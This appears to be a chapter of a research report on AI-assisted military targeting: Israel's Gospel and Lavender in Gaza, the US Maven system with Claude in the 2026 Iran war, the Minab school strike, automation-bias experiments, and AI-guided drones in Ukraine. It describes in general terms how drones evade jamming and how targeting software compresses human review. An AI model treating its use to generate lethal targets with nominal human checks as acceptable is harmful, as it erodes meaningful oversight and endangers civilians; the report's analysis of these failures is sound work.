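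The Post also described a shortcut for estimating how many civilians were in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided by its normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. A soldier in the unit pointed out that children often have no phone and that batteries run out. A district average also can't show that three displaced families have moved into one house. The soldier said that calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

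In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers. *NAZA* argues that Israel killed civilians deliberately, as a matter of policy. The film is not fully independent of the earlier reporting, because Abraham had already published some of the testimony in +972 and elsewhere. The IDF rejected the film's claims about AI-assisted targeting, according to The Times of Israel's *Daily Briefing Sept. 14* (2026).

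### The pace of bombing in Gaza

The IDF said that it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war. The figures that +972 Magazine collected from several sources for earlier wars show a much slower pace:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
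| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Two days into the 2023 war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange. Two people familiar with the campaign told The Washington Post that the target bank did run low and that the Gospel refilled it.

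The pace of strikes suggests that the IDF had a new supply of targets. After the first two days, it struck about 400 targets a day until the fifth day, then about 410 a day for the next 30 days. In 2014 and 2021, the air force had run short of targets while striking far fewer. Part of the later total came from strikes supporting ground troops, who entered Gaza in late October and could locate targets when they came under fire. The figures are consistent with the officers' account, but they don't prove that software supplied most of the targets.

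By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed, a count that does not separate fighters from civilians. A United Nations analysis of satellite images found that by July 2025 the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings, or 78% of all structures in Gaza.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The US Maven Smart System, which Katrina Manson described to Democracy Now! as a kind of "Google Earth for war", shows possible targets on a map. Users can pair a target with a weapon and click through the remaining steps towards a strike. Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Washington Post sources who said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates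 and ranked them by importance. According to Tech Brew, identifying targets on this scale took about 2,000 analysts for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly takes about 20 people with Maven.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners can prepare an opening day over months, so the later pace is more informative about the speed of target selection. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Trump administration had counted 11,000 targets by the end of March. Vision of Humanity reports that US Central Command had counted 13,000 by 9 April, which matches the figure of 13,000 in 40 days cited earlier, but O'Connor writes that the campaign reached that total within a month.

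*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports a total of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to displaying it on a screen. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, and nobody has disclosed AI's role in the first day's strike on the school in Minab.

A shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets probably limited the American campaign more than software did. A US official told Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the country could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000, according to TechYes. At 5,000 a day, the US could have hit the first 13,000 targets in less than three days, but it actually hit fewer than 500 a day.

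By July, few targets remained in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources Axios interviewed and O'Connor cites. Faster software can find the remaining launchers sooner but can't add more. When officers in Gaza ran short of targets, they lowered the score at which a person became one.

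Destroying many targets had not ended the war. In late November, almost nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, the former US official quoted earlier, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems do not address whether striking more targets will achieve the war's aims. Commanders can count strikes much more easily than they can measure the enemy's willingness to give in.

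### Permissive rules as the explanation

Israel, not its software, decided how many civilians it was willing to kill. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, published by The New York Times in December 2024, found that Israeli orders had greatly widened the set of targets and raised the number of civilians that officers could endanger in each strike. The reporters verified the orders with officers familiar with them. On this view, the orders explain the deaths, and the software only helped the army carry out those orders.

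The 2021 war is good evidence for that view. The Gospel was already producing 100 targets a day then, but the army rarely bombed the homes of junior members, and its overall pace was no higher than in 2012. Changes during the war in Gaza also support it. After the first week, the army lowered the number of civilian deaths it permitted per junior target from 15 to five. An officer told +972 that, until the army raised the limit again, this made attacks much harder because the whole family was often at home. The New York Times found that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined, even though it still had the software in those later months.

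One of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. If so, most of it happened before the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Other sources said the lists expanded after that, so the officers' accounts don't fully agree.

But rules alone did not give Israel enough targets. Two days into the war, its leaders already wanted far more strikes than the army had documents for. They could have bombed without documents, as Netanyahu reportedly urged. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without such software. In Gaza, AI seems to have added the ability to bomb at great speed while still documenting each target. Ben Daniel argues that this made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

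Speed also weakens rules that apply to one strike at a time. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike allows up to 50 deaths a day with 10 strikes, but 2,000 with 400 strikes. A limit on total deaths per day would prevent this increase, but The New York Times reported that Israel's military leadership removed its daily limit.

A comparison with the 2014 war gives a rough sense of how much each factor contributed. That war killed about 2,250 Palestinians by the United Nations' count, or roughly 0.4 for each target struck. By 11 November 2023, the new war had killed 11,078, or about 0.7 per target. Both counts include fighters and people killed in ground combat. The number of targets was about two and a half times as high as in 2014, and deaths per target had nearly doubled. Looser rules are the most obvious reason for the rise in deaths per target, but they also added to the number of targets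 by allowing strikes on junior members' homes.

In Iran, deaths per target were much lower than in Gaza. Israel said it struck over 4,000 targets in Iran, in addition to the 13,000 struck by the United States, and Rudaw reports that between 3,468 and 3,636 Iranians had been killed by early April. That is about 0.2 deaths per target, and the attackers in this war also relied heavily on AI. Gaza is far more crowded, and Israel bombed people in their homes there. Fast targeting therefore doesn't lead to a fixed level of harm per strike. The objection is strongest on this point, but it explains less well how Israel sustained so many strikes.

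### Whether speed shortens wars

Supporters of faster targeting argue that it can save lives overall. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel destroys its enemies' capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. If an enemy fires from 200 rocket launchers every day, destroying them in two days instead of 20 spares many people from rocket fire and may persuade the enemy to stop sooner.

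But faster targeting reduces the total number of strikes only if it shortens the war by a larger factor than it raises the daily pace, and that did not happen in Gaza. At 429 targets a day, the IDF needed about two weeks to match its total for all of 2014. The war was still going on when Misztal's remarks appeared, 14 months after it began, and the Health Ministry had by then counted 45,000 dead. The evidence from Iran is also discouraging. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found in June that the United States had achieved none of President Trump's stated goals. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again there, even with AI's help.

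These two wars don't disprove the claim. Israel's aim in 2023, to destroy Hamas, was much more ambitious than its aims in 2014, and a slower campaign might have lasted even longer. The Post's sources also said that Maven and Claude reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which may have saved the lives of people Iran was attacking.

Still, the argument depends on the targets. Destroying a launcher stops it from firing, and the enemy may take months to replace it, but killing a junior fighter at home may have little effect on a force that can recruit another. One officer interviewed by +972 expected the bombing to make recruitment much easier for Hamas, because nearly every family in Gaza had lost someone. If that happens, faster killing could prolong the conflict.

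### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To separate the effects of software and rules, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether software proposed the target, what score it gave, how long people spent checking it, which limits on civilian harm applied that day, and how many people died. They could then compare strikes before and after Israel changed its policies. If the rules mattered most, strikes and deaths should have fallen sharply when Israel lowered the limit from 15 civilians to five, even though the software stayed the same. If the software mattered most, strikes on junior members should have jumped when the army approved Lavender's lists, even between days with the same limit. The two could also have reinforced each other, in which case strikes would have increased most when the army had both a long list of targets and a high limit.

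To test whether speed shortens wars, researchers would have to compare campaigns with similar aims and measure how the enemy's ability and willingness to fight changed. They can't use strike totals for this, because the totals rise whether or not the strikes achieve anything.

Armed forces hold most of the necessary data, but some of it may not exist. Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher, told O'Connor that armed forces can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse if they don't assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations. In Israel, intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. A former senior official told the Post that even the people preparing them may not have known.

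## Why human approval may not catch the machine's errors

Human approval of every strike, which governments often cite in response to worries about targeting software, protects civilians only if the person approving can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. In February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Iran that had been on an American target list for years, although several groups of people were supposed to check the list.

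### How a wrong target gets past several checks

Suppose analysts record a building as a barracks in 2012. Four years later a clinic replaces the barracks, but nobody updates the record. When war comes, targeting software uses the record to pair the building with a suitable missile and add it to a list with coordinates, a priority and a casualty estimate. An officer who opens the entry sees a finished proposal. The most important information, the building's use, is many years old but looks as reliable as everything else on the screen.

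To check a target properly, an officer would have to find recent satellite images, compare them with old ones and search for the address online. An officer with only a few minutes can more easily confirm that the coordinates match, the missile suits the building and the casualty estimate is below the limit. A target can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The casualty estimate may even make the strike look safer, because planners who mistake a hospital for a barracks don't expect patients.

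The people who approve a target may rely on one another, so they can all do their jobs conscientiously without anyone looking at the target itself. For example, a lawyer may assume that analysts have confirmed what a building is, while the analysts assume that someone would have removed an outdated entry from the target list. The commander then sees that both have approved the target.

Suppose each of three reviewers would miss one wrong target in five. If they work independently, all three will approve only 1 wrong target in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third trust the first, all three will approve 1 in 5. If all three consult the same outdated record, they will miss every error in it. Adding a fourth reviewer who uses that record wouldn't help, but a reviewer with a recent photograph might catch the errors.

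### Review time for 1,000 targets

Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, but a simple formula gives the time available for any number of reviewers:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

About 20 people reportedly now identify targets on this scale. If all 20 spent 12 hours only reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have 14.4 minutes per target (20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000). The table shows how this time changes with the number of reviewers, and when two people must check each target separately.

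| Reviewers | Time per target | Time for each of two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The last row uses the number of analysts reportedly needed for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People would have less time per target than the table shows, since they also take breaks, wait for images and argue about difficult cases. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would take 42 people a full 12-hour shift. One person could review them all in less than six hours by spending 20 seconds on each, as an Israeli officer reported doing with Lavender's suggestions.

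The formula fits targets that software finds during a war better than it fits opening-day targets, which planners can prepare in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that fixed sites usually come from a list that the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. But a long list takes a long time to keep current. Before the Iran war, analysts had thousands of records to update and did not finish.

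### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may not question a recommendation even when they have enough time to do so. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all of them knew that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

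*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes a newer experiment that comes closer to targeting. Holbrook and colleagues showed people a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. Participants then saw one picture again without its mark, decided which it was and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random answer, after which participants could change their own. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

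Participants in that experiment had almost no way to check the robot's answer, so they may have deferred to it because they doubted their own memory. A targeting officer can ask for another image, but an officer with only a minute to decide has little more chance to check than the participants did.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested who is most likely to defer to AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first answered alone, then some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves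 and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

If the same pattern holds among officers, a short training course could make them more likely to accept bad recommendations. This would be a particular problem when an armed force introduces a system quickly, as the US is doing with Maven. But Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public, and neither of the other two experiments specifically recruited military staff. Trained officers who answer for their decisions might check more carefully, although experience does not fully prevent such errors. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier and colleagues found that airline pilots in a simulator shut down a working engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed no fire.

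AI may still make targeting more accurate overall, even with automation bias. Suppose analysts working alone get 10% of targets wrong, while software gets 5% wrong and its reviewers catch two in five of those errors. About 3% of the approved targets would then be wrong. But if the software also raised the number of targets from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong ones would rise from 10 to about 30.

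### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The building had once been inside the base.

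Anyone who compared old and new satellite images could see that the building was no longer part of the base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. The school had also been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

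Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) cites public reports that an American analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. The analyst had entered the changes in a separate digital tool not connected to the official targeting database, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which summarises CNN's reporting.

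That official database dates from the 1980s, and staff have to update it by hand. The Pentagon's AI-supported replacement was years behind schedule. In the rush before the war, CNN's sources said, analysts first updated records on moving targets and on sites that threatened US forces. Fixed sites came later, and nobody updated the decade-plus-old record for the base next to the school.

Both databases warned users that the information needed checking. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the targets. Two of the sources cited "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes another source, who said officials worked out the cause within days: "It was obviously old info."

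### How many people died

The first reports came out of a country that had largely shut down its internet, and outside researchers could not get in. Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) carried an Associated Press reconstruction which noted that no public list of the dead existed. The published counts differ in their totals and in how many of the dead were children:

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
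|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | no total | at least 110 |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | most of them |
| State media, as cited by CNN | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| The Washington Post, 11 March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The judiciary's figure of 110 is probably a slip. Amnesty International (2026) notes that the agency broke it down into 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. The figure of 168 children is probably also wrong, because most other counts are around 120. Someone may have mistaken the Iranian total for the number of children and then added 14 teachers. The UN mission's count, reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), is the best available, and it differs from the prosecutor's total by only one.

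### The UN finding and the American inquiry

In September 2026 the mission, a panel of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that US forces had attacked indiscriminately, without doing enough to confirm that the building was a military target. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission called this more than negligence, because the US knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

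AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school was the missile's intended point of impact. The failure was in identifying the target, so better aim would not have helped.

The mission said the US was relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks from Washington, in which CNN's sources described an ordinary fixed target with an old label. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander would seem more believable if the database already listed the building as part of a base. But if the mission is right, updating the map would not have been enough, because someone also needed to verify the report about the commander.

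The Trump administration has not accepted responsibility, and the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. He also said the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and a base next door would not have made the school itself a lawful target.

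A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and, according to Cohen, submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since. The military completed two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced this stage. Another source told CNN that the two could have happened at the same time.

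In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the inquiry into the Minab school strike, using accounts from officials who knew them. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report as saying that the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, a compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October.

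### What is known about AI's role

Very little of this is on the public record. Satellite images confirm what the school looked like, and Cooper's testimony links the strike to a US attack. The US used Maven in the war. But the accounts of why the school stayed on the list, who skipped the warnings and what Maven contributed all come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been protecting their own offices.

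The most direct claim about AI's role is Bloomberg's report, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have had only nominal control.

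"Recommended" could also mean either that Maven singled out the building from new data or that it displayed an entry people had approved for years. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos thinks the second, an old-fashioned targeting mistake, is more likely. If so, a printed list from the same database would also have included the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

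Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that people were to blame and that AI would probably have avoided the error. They say that analysts either missed the school or failed to put it in the database, and that software could have found it by comparing images or searching the internet. If reviewers had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for an image comparison, but nobody has said whether they asked for one.

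The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports this view. US forces killed three Chinese citizens because of faulty intelligence, long before Maven existed. TRT World reports that George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

The later reports strengthen the case against the people involved. If CNN's sources are right, commanders overruled a machine that had correctly prompted them to check, which is the opposite of automation bias. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* calls the use of outdated data preventable because targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. The flags seem to have worked in this case.

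The software may still have contributed to the error. Software that lets a military strike 1,000 targets in a day also gives staff 1,000 entries to check, and CNN's sources said commanders skipped the warnings to save time. With a tenth as many targets, analysts might have reached the school's record, or planners might have left the base for later. But the commanders chose how fast to go, and years of unhurried reviews had failed to correct the building's record. There is much stronger evidence for the outdated record as a cause than for AI. To find out whether AI's speed also mattered, investigators would need to compare how staff handled warnings on busy and slower days.

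### Fewer people to check

The cuts described earlier had left Central Command with one civilian-harm specialist instead of ten when the war began. Citing The Intercept, Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, a cut of 78%, less than the 90% reported elsewhere. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database to track harm to civilians. The center's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike.

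The cuts may not be to blame for the strike, because nobody has shown that a full team would have caught the error. As the table of review times shows, ten people could have given 1,000 targets only about seven minutes each, and checking every target was not their job. A larger team might still have pressed analysts to start with sites near homes and schools, or objected when commanders wanted to skip the warnings. The one person left at Central Command had little chance of doing either.

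### The checks added after the strike

Central Command responded by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command also added more public information, of the kind that might have revealed the school's online presence, and tightened the reviews before a strike.

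These changes address the error in Minab fairly directly. A program that compared the 2013 and 2016 images would have had a good chance of detecting a new fence and three new entrances. It is unclear how often it would catch less obvious cases. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures.

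Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the target from one list, the old label can stay in the database and put the school on the next list. People also have to act on the flags. The databases already produced warnings in February, and if most records are old, most targets will carry a warning. A hurried commander who sees a warning on 800 of 1,000 targets learns almost nothing about which of them is a school. It would be much harder to ignore a warning that appeared on only five targets and came with a picture of children in the yard.

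### The USS Vincennes

Overloaded crews made fatal mistakes long before machine learning. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

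The Vincennes carried Aegis, the air defence system described earlier, which can fire automatically, but in this case the captain gave the order. Aegis had correctly tracked the plane as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led them to misread the data. The crew had also picked up a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

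The equipment also contributed to the error. The crew's displays gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so during a gunfight someone had to remember the last reading and compare it with the new one. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, describe another possible cause. The network linking the ships had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant military aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

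The case is good evidence that taking AI out of targeting would not make human judgement reliable. It also suggests that "trust the machine less" is poor general advice, since the crew would have done better to believe what Aegis had recorded. CNN's account of the ignored database warnings in Minab also supports this.

But we can learn little from this comparison about whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because the situations were so different. The Vincennes crew had minutes to decide about one aircraft and believed they were under attack. The Minab target had been on file for years, and nobody was attacking the people who approved it. The scale also differs, since a confused crew endangers whatever is near its ship, while one faulty database can supply wrong targets to every unit that uses it.

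After 1988 the US Navy paid for research on how teams make decisions under stress, and used it to improve displays and training. A display with an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might well have helped the Vincennes crew in the few minutes they had. The planners of the Minab strike needed a more basic fix, a way for an analyst's note to reach the database they took their targets from.

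## How cheap autonomous drones change the scale of killing

A Tomahawk, the type of missile that struck the school in Minab, costs around $2 million, so even the United States has to ration them. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, these drones now cause most of the casualties, and both countries are adding software that steers them and sometimes chooses what they hit. If software took over the whole attack, the number of people an army could kill would depend less on how many soldiers it has and more on how many drones it can buy.

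### How a drone steers itself to its target

The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small craft with four rotors and an explosive charge. Its pilot flies it into the target while watching live video from its camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on her interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers about adding AI to these drones.

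One kit she describes, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100. When the pilot sees a truck, they flip a switch and a red square appears around it. From then on, one algorithm follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. Ukrainian software can typically recognise a target from about a kilometre away in combat.

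Russia's Molniya, a winged drone made of foam and plywood, uses cruder software. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the software follows a high-contrast moving shape that the operator has marked, without classifying the object. This needs little computing power, but the software can't detect when the operator has marked an ambulance by mistake.

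Neither drone is an autonomous weapon in the sense defined earlier, because a person picks the target. But a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and if the radio link fails in that time, nobody can call off the attack, even if a passer-by walks up to the truck.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards terminal guidance

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, so an ordinary drone loses contact with its pilot on the final approach, when aim matters most. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lock on to the target from a kilometre away and let the drone cross the jammed area by itself. Some drones can also hold their height, speed and direction through a larger jammed zone until the pilot regains contact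 on the other side.

The radio link has other weaknesses. Hills and buildings block it as the drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. The video can also arrive two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a place the truck has already left.

Armies can keep a person in control until impact by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. But the cable adds weight, leaving less capacity for explosives and batteries.

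Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in Russian V2U drones intercepted in mid-2025, but no communication equipment in those intercepted in October and November. The V2U carries a commercial Nvidia computer and reportedly searches for targets by itself using YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition network. Without a radio link, defenders have no signal to jam, but operators can't call off the drone after launch either. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

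### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

Bondar's interviewees said that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to 70–80%. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without it. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges and assumes that a drone costs $500 and the guidance kit adds $100.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
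| Typical pilot | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |

These hit rates come from interviews, not a controlled comparison, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. Soldiers may also use guided drones against easier targets. The low hit rate reported without guidance is credible, though. The RUSI report *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. At these prices, the kit pays for itself if it raises a typical pilot's hit rate from 15% to just over 18%, a much smaller improvement than its makers believe it provides.

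A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. Operators told Bondar that the guidance reliably steers a drone to a tank or trench but not necessarily to its weakest point, so a guided drone may only damage a tank that a skilled pilot would have destroyed.

Shorter training may matter as much as lower cost. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. An army that loses its best pilots can therefore replace them much faster.

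In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and said this would increase their killing power twelvefold. The hit rates above imply a smaller gain. Two million drones with a 15% hit rate would produce 300,000 hits. Giving half of them guidance with a 75% hit rate would raise the total to 900,000, or three times as many. Ukraine also may not have received the drones it wanted.

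The evidence of large-scale use is better for two other classes of drone. The first is the Molniya, a Russian attack drone whose mass-produced versions all have basic AI guidance. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, an older attack drone. A Lancet costs around $50,000. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, although versions with better cameras and satellite links cost around $5,000. The second class is Ukraine's AI-guided drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Ukraine has used large numbers of them against Russian supply convoys since late 2025. These drones endanger drivers and depots far behind the front.

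### Drones' share of battlefield casualties

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 27 October 2026 that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). In September, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or 71%. Monthly casualties from drones peaked in March at almost 34,000.

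*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a higher figure that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave in September, but it is drones' share of battlefield strikes, not casualties. The two shares can differ widely because many drone strikes hit equipment or empty positions, while one shell can injure several people.

All of these numbers come from one side in the war. The ministry says it has video of every drone hit and that a separate government body verifies each one, which makes it harder to invent hits outright. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. Drones also film their own attacks, while artillery crews often can't see what they have hit, so drones' share probably looks somewhat larger than it is. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian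 Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) repeats the ministry's total, but it isn't independent confirmation because ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency.

The figures also combine drones flown by hand, drones with terminal guidance and any that choose their own targets, so they can't show how much AI contributed. They do show that cheap drones can kill on an enormous scale.

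### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist and Ars Technica reported that autonomous drones had killed at least two Russian soldiers in a single test near the eastern Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. People chose the area and launched the drones, but nobody chose or approved the individual targets.

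The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who has a commercial interest in it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area, as quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim and officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

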